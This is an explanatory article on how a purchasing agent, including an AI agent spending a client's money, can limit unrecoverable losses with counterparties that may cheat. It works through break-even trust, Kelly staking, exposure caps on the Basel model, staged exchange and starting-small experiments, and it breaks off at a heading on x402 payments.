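# Limiting unrecoverable losses when dealing with counterparties that may deceive

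## What can be lost for good when a counterparty cheats

Counterparty risk is the chance that the other side of a deal will not do what it agreed to do. Nearly every deal carries some of it, because the two sides rarely perform at the same instant. A buyer who pays on Monday for goods due on Friday depends on the seller for four days, and a seller who ships first and bills later depends on the buyer in the same way. Businesses have developed many ways to let people deal with parties they have no particular reason to trust. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: building contractors provide performance bonds, online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment in escrow, and traders in financial markets post margin with a clearing house.

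An *agent* is any party that decides and acts in a deal, whether a person, a firm or software. An *AI agent* is software that a language model controls. Many agents act for a *client*, the person or organisation whose money they spend. The *counterparty* is the other side of the deal. A *default* is any failure to do what was agreed, through deceit, inability or error.

Suppose a purchasing agent holds $10,000 of its client's money and needs data. A seller it has never dealt with offers ten batches at $400 each. Each batch is worth $500 to the agent and costs the seller $300 to make, so an honest sale of all ten leaves each side $1,000 better off. The seller wants the full $4,000 in advance.

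*Exposure* is what the agent would lose if its counterparty defaulted now, and it changes as the deal proceeds. Before the agent pays, it can lose only a good bargain. Once it pays, its exposure is $4,000, and after four good batches arrive, that falls to $2,400, the value of the data it has paid for but not received. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, written by an international committee of central banks, defines current exposure in much the same way. It also distinguishes the loss of a transaction's full value, which happens when a party delivers and gets nothing back, from the much smaller cost of replacing a deal that fell through before settlement.

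An agent may get back some of its losses from a bank, a court or an insurer. An *unrecoverable loss* is one that neither these nor any later effort can restore or compensate for.

### Deceit, incompetence and bad luck

Suppose the third batch is useless. The seller may have sent junk on purpose, may not know how to clean data, or may have lost a server to a fire. The buyer sees the same bad file in each case. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the general reason, which is that the outcome depends partly on what the other party did and partly on chance. An observer therefore cannot infer the other party's conduct from the outcome alone.

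The cause of a loss doesn't affect its size, but it does affect when it happens. Fires and mistakes strike whether the agent has $40 or $4,000 outstanding, while a seller who means to cheat can wait until the exposure is greatest. An agent that has seen nine small deals go well has learned a lot about the seller's competence, but less about what the seller will do when the tenth deal is large.

A counterparty can deceive an agent because it knows something the agent does not. It may know what kind of seller it is, which economists call a hidden type, and the resulting problem is *adverse selection*. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) modeled this with used cars. In a dollar version of his model, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and 50% more to buyers. Only the owner knows how good a given car is. At a price of $1,000, the owners of the better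 cars keep them, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and no buyer will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more owners drop out and the average falls again. This repeats at every lower price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest trade among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money buyers lose to cheats.

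An agent's offer to prepay $4,000 for data similarly appeals most to dishonest sellers. An honest seller would make a profit of $1,000, while a seller of empty files would keep nearly the whole $4,000.

After the two have agreed, the counterparty may also do something the agent cannot see. This is hidden action, or *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. Arrow's example is fire insurance, which makes the owner less careful and can even make arson profitable. In the data purchase, even a seller who meant to deliver still has $3,000 of production costs ahead when the money arrives, and can save all of it by sending junk. Checking references beforehand helps less against hidden action than against a hidden type, so the agent needs terms that leave the seller something to lose until the last batch is in.

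### Four kinds of unrecoverable loss

Whether money lost to a cheating counterparty is gone for good depends on how the agent sent it. A *final payment* is one that the payer cannot reverse once it has settled. CPMI describes final settlement as irrevocable and unconditional, in contrast to a provisional transfer, which at least one party keeps a right to revoke. After a card purchase, for example, the buyer can often still recover money that has reached the seller's account. If the buyer instead makes a final payment of $4,000 and the seller vanishes, the buyer cannot reverse it.

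An agent can also lose an investment that is useful only in this deal. Suppose it spends $700 on software to read the seller's file format, which nobody else uses. If the seller defaults, the software is worthless even if the agent recovers the full price it paid the seller. Even without defaulting, the seller could use the agent's dependence to demand better terms, which is known as hold-up. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the sociologist Coleman described roughly a hundred instrument makers around Nuremberg. After painful experiences, nearly all had decided to train no more apprentices and let their crafts die with them. They no longer trusted young people to submit to the long and tedious training, and a master cannot recover the years put into an apprentice who gives up.

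Information is even harder to take back, because a refund doesn't undo a disclosure. To get the right data, the agent has to describe what it needs, and the description may give away the client's plans. If the agent reveals that a batch priced at $400 is worth $500 to it, the seller may raise the price.

The remaining kind of loss comes from access. A seller may ask for a login to the client's storage to deliver the batches directly, and granting it puts everything the login opens at risk. According to Hua and colleagues, the central difficulty of delegating work to AI agents is that clients must hand over funds, code, credentials or permissions before anyone can verify the result, which makes the possible loss hard to bound in advance. They distinguish tasks that risk only the fee from tasks that give the provider control of the client's own funds, such as currency trading. But they count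 tax filing as a fee-only task, even though the harms they list from a botched filing include penalties, audits and legal disputes, which aren't limited to the amount of the fee.

An agent knows the most it can lose from sending money or making an investment, because it chose both sums. The maximum loss from sharing information or granting access is often unknown. If a counterparty misuses credentials shared for a $4,000 purchase, the client can lose far more than $4,000, so an agent that treats the price as the maximum loss underestimates the risk.

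### The break-even chance of honesty

Coleman treated the decision to trust someone as a bet, and illustrated it with a story from Hambros, a London merchant bank. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and that he needed the money within half an hour. The manager arranged it by telex in minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork. He knew exactly what Hambros could lose. The possible gain, the shipowner's future business, was harder to estimate. The chance of repayment was the least certain, and it depended on both the shipowner's honesty and his ability to pay.

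Let *p* be the chance that the counterparty performs, *G* the agent's gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not. The agent expects to come out ahead when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Coleman wrote the condition as *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of honesty:

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If we assume for illustration that the shipowner's goodwill was worth £10,000 to Hambros, the manager needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of him. For the data purchase with payment in advance, *L* is $4,000 and *G* is $1,000, so *p\** is 0.80.

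An agent that thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the seller is honest should refuse those terms, because it would lose $500 on average. If the loss were capped at $1,000 and the gain stayed the same, the agent would expect to make $400 and should accept, even though it trusts the seller no more than before. With a lower cap, it would need even less trust to accept.

| Loss if the seller cheats | Gain if the seller is honest | Break-even chance of honesty |
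|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $1,000 | 0.80 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.67 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.50 |
| $400 | $1,000 | 0.29 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 0.09 |

An agent can therefore trade sensibly with parties it does not trust if it has a safeguard that cuts *L* by a larger proportion than the gain. Buying less reduces both by the same proportion. A single prepaid batch puts $400 at risk for a gain of $100, so the agent would lose less to a cheat, but the break-even chance is still 0.80 and the agent would need just as much confidence in the seller.

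Safeguards also cost money. If one costs *c* whether or not the seller is honest, the break-even chance of honesty becomes (*L* + *c*) / (*L* + *G*). For the data purchase, a device that caps the loss at $1,000 and costs $200 makes this chance 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the device were free. If it cost $1,000, it would cancel the whole gain, and the deal would not be worthwhile even with a seller certain to be honest.

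Paying after delivery doesn't help much either, because the seller then bears the risk. A seller who makes all ten batches first risks $3,000 to earn $1,000, and needs to be at least 75 per cent sure the buyer will pay. A third party can sometimes solve this problem. In Coleman's story, the Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which owed it the £200,000 whatever the shipowner did.

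The formula weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, which is reasonable for small stakes but doubtful when a loss would wipe out the budget. It also treats *p* as a fixed fact about the seller, although the terms offered affect which sellers come forward and how they behave once paid. Large prepayments attract cheats, so an agent that lowers its exposure needs less trust and may also meet more honest counterparties.

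### Why AI agents make the question pressing

This reasoning also applies to people, but it matters more for AI agents because they can hold budgets and pay without asking anyone. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, divides a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. It finds a tension between AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic, and payment systems built on fixed rules and finality. The main danger, according to the note as quoted by Fintech News Singapore, is letting such systems "make irreversible payments without proper controls, checks, or accountability".

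AI agents also deal with strangers, and do so quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats distrust as the default between agents on the open internet, where no common authority governs both sides. Failures there can spread faster than a person can step in. Agents' identities are also short-lived, so the threats of dismissal and lawsuits that restrain human staff do little to restrain them. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, leaves open who should vouch for an agent's identity. It also suggests that agents may need to make smaller, faster and more numerous payments than existing systems can support.

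The sums are modest so far. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that businesses mostly kept their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs such as processing documents and answering customer queries. The most widely used payment standard built for AI agents, x402, lets software pay for a web resource by blockchain transfer, with no card issuer to reverse it. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying*, counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains, or roughly 26 cents a payment, and judged that most of the volume did not come from AI agents. Even so, an AI agent making ten payments of that size every second to a worthless service would empty the $10,000 budget in a little over an hour.

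## How much to put at risk with one counterparty

A deal can pass the break-even test and still ruin an agent that repeats it with all its money. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps finding prepaid offers like the data seller's, at $400 for a batch worth $500. It believes each seller has a 90% chance of being honest, above the 80% needed to break even. After each honest deal, it turns the data into cash and puts the whole sum into the next one.

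Every dollar staked returns $1.125 on average, so the expected value of the $10,000 after 20 deals is about $105,000. But one default leaves the agent with nothing. The chance that 20 independent sellers are all honest is 0.9²⁰, so the agent has a 12% chance of ending with about $867,000 and an 88% chance of losing everything.

Kelly (1956) described the same trap in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. His gambler receives baseball results over a noisy private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. Betting everything each time gives him the highest expected capital, but he is certain to go broke if he never stops. Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that a gambler with an edge who always makes the smallest possible bet has the lowest chance of ruin but also the lowest expected gain.

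### The Kelly rule

Kelly's solution was to stake a fixed fraction of current capital and choose the fraction that makes capital grow fastest. Let *f* be the fraction, *b* the return on each dollar staked if the counterparty performs, *p* the chance that it performs and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance that it defaults and the whole stake is gone. An honest deal multiplies the agent's capital by 1 + *bf*, and a default multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *W* honest deals and *L* defaults, in any order, a starting capital *V*₀ has become

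*V* = *V*₀ (1 + *bf*)^*W* (1 − *f*)^*L*

Over many deals the share of honest ones settles near *p* and the share of defaults near *q*. The logarithm of capital then grows per deal by

*g*(*f*) = *p* log(1 + *bf*) + *q* log(1 − *f*)

Growth is fastest where the slope of *g* is zero, which happens when *pb*/(1 + *bf*) = *q*/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f*\* = *p* − *q*/*b*

Kelly worked out the even-money case, *b* = 1, and more complicated bets on several outcomes at once. Thorp, a mathematician who used the rule to play blackjack in the 1960s, gives the general form.

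For the data deals *b* is 0.25, so at 90% honesty *f*\* = 0.90 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.50, which means the agent should stake half its capital. A default then costs half its capital and an honest deal adds 12.5%, so it takes about six honest deals to recover from one default. At 90% honesty the agent gets nine honest deals per default on average, so its capital grows. If 18 of 20 sellers are honest, $10,000 becomes about $20,800. That is far below the $105,000 average from staking everything, but the agent has a fair chance of getting it.

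Staking more than *f*\* slows growth, and in this example staking more than about 81% reverses it. An agent that stakes more than that will lose nearly everything in the long run, even though it is right about the sellers and every deal has a positive expected value.

### Why practitioners stake less than the rule allows

With *b* at 0.25, the rule reduces to *f*\* = 5*p* − 4, so each percentage point change in the estimated rate of honesty changes the stake by five percentage points of capital. The right stake is 50% of capital if sellers are honest 90% of the time, 25% if they are honest 85% of the time, and nothing at 80%. The table shows the long-run growth of capital per deal for several stakes.

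| Share of capital staked | Sellers 90% honest | Sellers 85% honest | Sellers 80% honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | +1.4% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| 25% | +2.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| 50% | +3.7% | −0.4% | −4.3% |
| 100% | ruin | ruin | ruin |

An agent that stakes half its capital because it believes sellers are honest 90% of the time will slowly lose money if the true rate is 85%. Experience won't quickly correct the mistake, because the same record can easily occur at different rates of honesty. The chance of getting exactly 18 good deals out of 20 is 29% if sellers are honest 90% of the time, 23% if the rate is 85%, and 14% if it is 80%. From that record, the agent can't tell whether to stake half its capital or none.

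Thorp warns that overbetting does much more harm than underbetting, so he deliberately kept his estimates low when he tested a sports-betting system in 1994. The system made a profit of $123,000 on a $50,000 bankroll in 101 days of betting. He also expects investors to overestimate their edge in the stock market more often than they underestimate it, partly because successful methods attract competitors.

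The usual remedy is *fractional Kelly*, staking a set share of *f*\*, often half. In Thorp's approximation for many small bets, half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth rate and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from one in two to one in eight. For the data deals, it keeps about 70% of the growth if sellers are 90% honest, and still makes money if they are only 85% honest.

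Fractional Kelly can also be read as a correction to the estimate. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites results showing that a fractional stake based on full information is equivalent to a full Kelly stake based on *shrinkage* estimates, which are raw estimates moved toward a more cautious value. An agent that stakes half Kelly acts as if it believed only half of its apparent edge. In the data example the equivalence is exact. Half of the 50% stake is 25%, which is also the full Kelly stake for sellers who are 85% honest. That 85% is midway between the agent's estimate of 90% and the break-even 80%.

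Some practitioners risk much less than the Kelly stake. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives the example of the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who thought an investment in one company had an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing it all. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Ziemba thinks this was reasonable because Pabrai might have miscalculated and had other investments available.

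### The dispute over the logarithm

Economists already used the logarithm as a *utility function*, a measure of how much someone values different amounts of money. A person with logarithmic utility values every doubling of wealth equally. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, objected that Kelly's rule is right only for such people. He accepted that someone who follows it through a long sequence of bets is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone who does not, but that probability doesn't measure how bad the rare failures are. Samuelson showed that for people whose utility is a power of wealth rather than its logarithm, the rule is not even a good approximation, however long the sequence.

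In letters to Ziemba he illustrated this with three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth *w*, Dick's is log *w*, and Harriet's is −1/*w*, which makes her the most cautious. In the data deals at 90% honesty, Tom should stake about 76% of his capital, Dick 50% and Harriet 29%. If Dick persuaded Harriet to stake 50%, she would be worse off by her own standards, even over a thousand more deals.

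Kelly anticipated the misunderstanding and wrote that his reason for using the logarithm had "nothing to do with" the value the gambler attached to money. He used it because logarithms of successive gains add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, supported this reading by proving that the expected ratio of any other strategy's fortune to that of Kelly's is never more than one. The proof requires no assumption about the gambler's preferences. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* similarly argues that the logarithm is a growth rate over time, which Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed logarithmic utility in the 18th century, mistook for a psychological fact.

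These replies establish where the rule comes from, but they don't answer Samuelson's question, which was whether everyone should want the fastest growth. Ziemba, who has used the rule for decades, grants that the objections are correct in theory. He illustrates them with 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Full Kelly betting multiplied the starting $1,000 more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but left $18 in the worst run. Half Kelly did so only once, but its worst result was $145, and it finished with more than the starting $1,000 in 954 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

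*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the advantage of Kelly betting takes many rounds to appear in risky ventures. Thorp's figures for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time imply that after 10,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who bet half as much.

When an agent is spending someone else's money, how much it should risk depends largely on the client's wealth and attitude to risk. The rule applies to all the capital the client could invest. If the $10,000 is a small part of that, losing it is a setback, and the budget is already a cautious stake. Kelly discussed a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and concluded that he should bet the dollar wherever the expected return is highest. A client who tops up an agent's allowance every week and takes out the profits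 is in much the same position. If the $10,000 is all the capital the client has, the client should think more like Harriet.

### Limits per deal, per counterparty and in total

The formula assumes that one deal ends before the next begins. A busy agent has many deals open at once, so a limit on each deal doesn't cap its total losses. Ten $400 orders placed with one seller on the same morning each meet a $400 limit, but together they put $4,000 at risk with that seller. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the total outstanding with each counterparty, and another on the total across all counterparties.

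Spreading money across counterparties helps more when they fail independently. If the agent risks $5,000 with one seller who is 90% likely to be honest, it has a 10% chance of losing all of it. If it instead risks $500 with each of ten independent sellers, each also 90% likely to be honest, that chance falls to one in ten billion, although the average loss is still $500. Capital also grows faster, by about 6.1% a round instead of 3.7%. If the sellers were truly independent, that would justify committing nearly the whole budget.

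If the ten sellers are one person using ten names, the 10% chance of losing everything comes back. An agent that had put $1,000 with each name would be staking its whole capital on one party, as in the 20 deals above, and its accounts would not show this. New names are easy to create online, so an agent can't count them as evidence of independence. Thorp's analysis of two favorable bets made at the same time shows that when the outcomes always match, the best stake on each bet is half the best stake for one alone, so the total does not rise. An agent that suspects a common owner should therefore apply one counterparty limit to the whole group.

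Honest sellers can also fail together. Ten of them may resell data from the same supplier or run on the same cloud service. The agent also screens them all the same way, so if cheats have discovered a flaw in its method, its 90% estimate of honesty is wrong for all of them at once, and spreading money among the sellers it has approved offers little protection. This is the best argument for a total limit. An agent with $10,000 could treat everything outstanding as one bet and apply half Kelly, which at 90% honesty gives a total limit of $2,500. Within that, it might allow $1,000 per counterparty and $400 per deal.

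### The Basel limit on bank lending

Banks have worked under rules of this kind for years. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, and its *Large exposures* standard caps a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is broadly shareholders' equity and similar funds, which absorb losses first. The cap is 15% for exposures between global systemically important banks. Banks must also report to their supervisor every exposure of 10% or more of Tier 1 capital.

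The standard is based on past failures of banks that had concentrated their lending. Ordinary capital rules don't address this risk because they treat a bank's portfolio as infinitely many tiny loans. The cap is meant to keep a bank solvent if its largest counterparty suddenly defaults. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose default caused large losses at several banks.

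The 25% limit applies to a whole *group of connected counterparties*. Companies are connected if one controls the other, which a bank must presume when one holds more than half of the other's voting rights. They are also connected if they are economically interdependent, meaning that trouble at one would probably spread to the other, for instance because one gets half its income from the other or because both depend on the same source of money to repay their loans. Because checking for interdependence takes effort, banks must do it only when an exposure exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. An agent could likewise investigate who is behind a seller only when the amount at risk is large enough to justify it.

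Under another provision, when a guarantee reduces a bank's exposure to a borrower, the bank must record an exposure to the guarantor instead. The same principle applies to other safeguards. An agent that puts $4,000 into escrow with a third party has moved much of its exposure to that party, and should count it there.

The cap ignores how likely a counterparty is to default, so a borrower with a spotless record faces the same 25% limit as a doubtful one. That looks crude beside the Kelly rule, but it is useful against deception because a counterparty can't raise the limit by faking evidence of its honesty. An agent can stake the smaller of the fractional Kelly amount and the fixed cap. It should probably set the cap below 25%, since a bank often recovers part of a bad loan, while an agent that makes an irreversible payment to a thief may recover nothing.

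### Larger losses and adversaries who adapt

So far a default has cost exactly the stake. Thorp also gives the formula for a default that costs *a* times the stake:

*f*\* = (*bp* − *aq*) / (*ab*)

Suppose a dishonest data seller also misuses information that the agent had to disclose, doubling the loss (*a* = 2). If the seller is 90% likely to be honest, the right stake falls from 50% of capital to 5%. At *a* = 2.25, it is zero. For a shared login, *a* is unknown, so the agent can't use the formula to set a stake and has to limit the access before it can sensibly limit the payment.

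Like the break-even formula, the Kelly rule assumes a fixed chance that the counterparty is honest, which a patient cheat can exploit. Suppose a seller delivers small orders until the agent's estimate of its honesty rises from 85% to 97%. The full Kelly stake rises from 25% of capital to 85%, and the seller then disappears with the money. The agent updated correctly from the evidence, but the seller had produced that evidence to raise the stake. A fixed cap limits how far the stake can grow, though an adversary who knows or guesses the cap can still behave well until the stake reaches it and then cheat.

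The adversary can then return under a new name. If an agent stakes 25% of its remaining capital each time and loses it to the same cheat ten times, $10,000 shrinks to about $560, though in theory it never reaches zero. Exposure limits cap what the agent can lose at one moment but not its total losses over time, so it also needs a stopping rule. For example, it might open no new deals once defaults have cost it $1,000. With the total exposure limit of $2,500, it would then lose less than $3,500 even if every remaining counterparty cheated.

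A stopping rule of this kind will sometimes halt a profitable business. If one honest-looking seller in ten defaults on a $400 order, the agent will reach $1,000 in losses after about 30 deals, but the 27 good deals will have earned $2,700. The client then has to decide whether the defaults were ordinary bad luck or the work of one adversary, and the record of 30 deals may look the same in either case.

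## Splitting a deal into small steps

An agent that will risk no more than $400 with any one seller can still make the $4,000 data purchase by paying for the ten batches one at a time and ordering each only after it has checked the one before. This is a *staged exchange*, a deal split into steps, where each step goes ahead only if both sides have honored the earlier ones.

A seller who never delivers now costs the agent $400 instead of $4,000. An honest seller still leaves the agent $1,000 better off, so the probability of honesty it needs to break even falls from 0.80 to 400/1,400, or 0.29.

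The saving depends on how quickly the agent can spot a bad batch. If the faults show up only after it has paid for three, it has $1,200 at risk and the break-even chance rises to 0.55. The batches must also be useful separately, or splitting the purchase exposes the agent to hold-up. Suppose the full set of ten is worth $5,000 but the first nine batches are worth nothing without the tenth. After nine payments, the agent has spent $3,600 on useless files. The seller can then demand far more than $400 for the last batch, because the agent would still do better to pay anything up to $5,000 than to walk away.

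### The patient cheat

A seller that means to cheat can wait until a later batch. If it defaults on batch *k*, the agent has made $100 on each earlier batch and lost $400 on this one. Overall, the agent loses $400 if the seller cheats on the first batch, breaks even if the seller cheats on the fifth, and gains $500 if the seller cheats on the tenth.

The seller also does best by waiting until the last batch to cheat. Ten honest deliveries earn it $1,000. If it delivers nine batches and keeps the tenth payment without delivering, it earns $900 plus $400, or $1,300. Cheating on any of the first six batches would earn it less than delivering all ten, provided the agent would otherwise have kept buying.

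So a buyer who simply keeps ordering until something goes wrong makes money even from this cheat. But a buyer who thinks ahead can see that the seller will default on the tenth batch, and so refuses to pay for it. That makes the ninth batch the last, and the seller then has no later sale to protect once it is paid. The buyer therefore refuses the ninth as well, then the eighth, and so on back to the first. Nobody trades, and the two sides forgo $2,000 between them.

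This *backward unravelling* requires the buyer to be certain that the seller cares only about money. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that even a little doubt can matter: if some people cooperate on principle, selfish players in a long enough game have reason to imitate them, even when principled people are very rare (recounted in Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, *Starting Small*, 2016).

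In the data purchase, the buyer will pay for the tenth and last batch only if it is at least 80% sure that the seller is principled. With two batches left, 64% is enough. Suppose selfish sellers imitate principled ones by delivering the ninth batch just often enough that 80% of all sellers deliver it. The probability that a seller who delivered it is principled is then 0.64/0.80, or 80%, which is enough for the buyer to pay for the tenth. Each extra batch multiplies the requirement by 0.8 again, so with ten batches to go, the buyer can start if it thinks there is about an 11% chance that the seller is principled. It should still expect some sellers to cheat toward the end.

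### Making the last step safe

If the buyer prepays for all ten batches of data, the seller can gain $3,000 by defaulting, the full cost of producing them. Paying batch by batch reduces the most the seller can gain to $300, the cost of producing the tenth batch. There are several ways to deal with the remaining incentive to default.

One is to leave the end date open. Suppose that after each batch there is a chance *d* that the buyer will want another, and that it never returns to a seller who has cheated. Defaulting saves the seller $300 now but costs it $100 on every later sale, and it can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) of those. Honesty pays if

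100 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 300

which means that *d* must be at least 0.75. The buyer needs a real prospect of further orders, and it shouldn't announce which one is the last. Even so, a seller who is about to close its business knows its own end date, whatever the buyer keeps to itself.

The buyer can also shrink the final steps. It might buy six full-size batches and then make each order a quarter of what is left to buy, starting with $400, $300 and $225. At each of these orders, the seller's profit on the remaining business equals what it could save by cheating. After eighteen such orders, about $9 is left to buy. In theory the unravelling could still start from there, but only if the seller thought it worth ruining the relationship for less than $7.

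Small steps add costs, though. If every order costs the two sides a combined $2 in fees and checking, ten orders use up $20 of their joint gain of $2,000. Splitting the same deal into a thousand $4 orders would use up all of it.

The remaining remedy is a penalty. A seller who would lose more than $300 by defaulting, whether in forfeited deposits or lost customers, has reason to deliver every batch, including the tenth. With full prepayment, the penalty would have to exceed $3,000. Staging therefore lets modest penalties secure deals that they otherwise could not.

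### Safe exchange between software agents

The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem for software agents, which can disappear easily and may not answer to any common law. His approach was to arrange deliveries and payments so that each side always has more to gain from the rest of the deal than from leaving. Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, set out the conditions. They are easiest to follow in terms of the unpaid balance *U*:

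cost to the seller of the undelivered goods ≤ *U* ≤ value to the buyer of the undelivered goods

The unpaid balance, *U*, must be high enough that the seller would rather finish the job than stop and keep the money it has, and low enough that the buyer would rather pay the rest than stop and keep the goods it has. A delivery changes the goods outstanding but not the balance, so *U* must meet the seller's limit just before the delivery and the buyer's limit just after it. A safe order exists only if some balance meets both limits at every step.

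| Batch to be delivered | Least the seller must still be owed | Most the buyer will still pay afterwards | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $3,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| 5th | $1,800 | $2,500 | $700 |
| 8th | $900 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 9th | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
| 10th | $300 | $0 | −$300 |

The buyer and seller can use the table to time payments. If the buyer prepays the full $400 for the eighth batch, the balance falls to $800 and the seller gains more by leaving. If the buyer instead pays $250 before delivery and $150 after, the balance at delivery is $950, which is within both limits.

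No schedule can make the ninth and tenth batches safe. Despotovic and Aberer call the result rather negative for isolated exchanges, because whoever has to act last gains by leaving. The exception is when the last item costs the seller nothing to hand over. Otherwise, defaulting must carry some cost to widen the limits. In this example, penalties totaling $300 would be enough, or $30 if the data were split into 100 batches of $40.

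If the goods differ, the order of delivery matters too. Despotovic and Aberer's algorithm starts with any items that cost the seller more than they are worth to the buyer, because delivering those first leaves more room to keep later steps safe. Finding a safe order is quick when the items' values are independent, but computationally hard when an item's value depends on which others have arrived.

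When no safe order exists, one side can knowingly take a risk. Despotovic and Aberer calculate how much trust that requires. If the buyer pays ahead for an item worth *v*, and the seller is honest with probability *p*, the buyer's expected gain is the full gain from the deal minus (1 − *p*)*v*. For the tenth batch, that is $1,000 − (1 − *p*) × $500. A buyer who insists on an expected gain of $700 needs *p* to be at least 0.4, and one who insists on $900 needs at least 0.8. The seller can instead take the risk by delivering before payment, or the two can share it. If none of these options meets both sides' minimum, the algorithm returns no solution and the agents should not trade on those terms.

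The method requires each side to know what every item is worth to the other, but a buyer has good reason to hide how much it values them. A dishonest seller can also misstate its costs. If it claims that a batch costs $100 to make when it really costs $300, the calculation will allow the buyer to prepay too much.

### Starting small with an unknown partner

A buyer who doesn't know what kind of seller it faces can use the early steps to find out. Joel Watson's 2002 paper *Starting Small and Commitment* models a long partnership in which neither side knows the other's type. The partners choose the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and good and bad types separate quickly. Good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at the start.

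A simplified version of the data purchase shows why the speed of growth matters. Suppose a bad seller is so inefficient that real data costs it $1.25 for every dollar it charges. To appear honest, it has to deliver real data and lose 25 cents on each dollar of orders. If the orders start at $10 and double each time, the seller gains by waiting, because it loses $77.50 on the first five orders and then steals $320 on the sixth. If they grow by 20% each time, waiting costs the seller more than it adds to the amount it can steal, so its best choice is to steal the first $10. But with this slower growth, even a buyer dealing with a good seller has to wait until the 22nd order for one larger than $400.

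A buyer who distrusts most sellers can still trade by keeping the first order with each one small. If she believes that 99 sellers in 100 will steal their first order, she can open with $1 each time and expect to lose $99 before finding an honest one. That loss is worth taking if trading with the honest seller gains her $1,000, though the search also takes time.

Increasing the size of a deal slowly does not expose every cheat. The seller in the main example makes data for $300 and sells it for $400, so it earns money while it waits to cheat. Only the prospect of later business, or a penalty, gives that seller a reason to stay honest.

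Partners may also be tempted to skip the remaining small steps once a few orders have gone well. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, examined what happens if they can revise their plans as they learn about each other. Under a strong condition on renegotiation, there is only one equilibrium, and the partners still start small in it. But types separate more slowly there than in the later paper, so a buyer who can't commit to its schedule may have to wait longer to learn whom it is dealing with.

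Trial orders can test ability as well as honesty. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large project. In the model, the tendency to start small is related to risk and to the cost of searching for a partner. Stakes can also increase in steps when one party gives another advice. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) models a sender who shares information with a receiver whose interests may differ from the sender's. When the possible conflict is large, increasing stakes are the only equilibrium arrangement in this model.

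### What people do in the laboratory

Andreoni and colleagues tested a short version of the idea with students at the University of Wisconsin. Anonymous pairs played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players could keep their tokens or give them to their partner, who received three times as many. Each player had ten tokens in total over the two rounds. A pair earned 60 tokens if both players gave everything away and 20 if both kept everything.

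In five sessions, a computer drew the split of the stakes at random. In two comparable new sessions, both players proposed a split and the computer picked one of the proposals. Each session had 22 players, who each played 20 games with a new partner every time. This gave 1,100 games with random splits and 440 with proposed ones.

Pairs earned most when about a third of the stakes came in the first round, whether the players or the computer had set the split. Players would have learned less from a smaller first round, because someone can look trustworthy at little risk by pushing one token when nine are still to come. Players moved toward this pattern with practice. On average, 36% of them chose to start small in the first six games, and 54% did in the last six. In another session with 40 games, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

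Letting players choose the stakes also seemed to help. Over the last ten games, pairs earned 2.5 tokens (about 10%) more when players had set the split. The gap shrank to 1.3 tokens after the researchers controlled for which splits came up. They suggest that a sensible proposal may itself signal an intention to cooperate.

Choosing the stakes helped, but only to a limited extent. In those last ten games, pairs averaged about 27 tokens with chosen stakes and 24 with random ones, when constant defection would have earned 20 and constant cooperation 60. This was a hard test, because the players were strangers who met for only two rounds and had no later business to protect. A buyer in the same position can expect starting small to improve its odds, but the final step will still be risky.

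### Paying per request with x402

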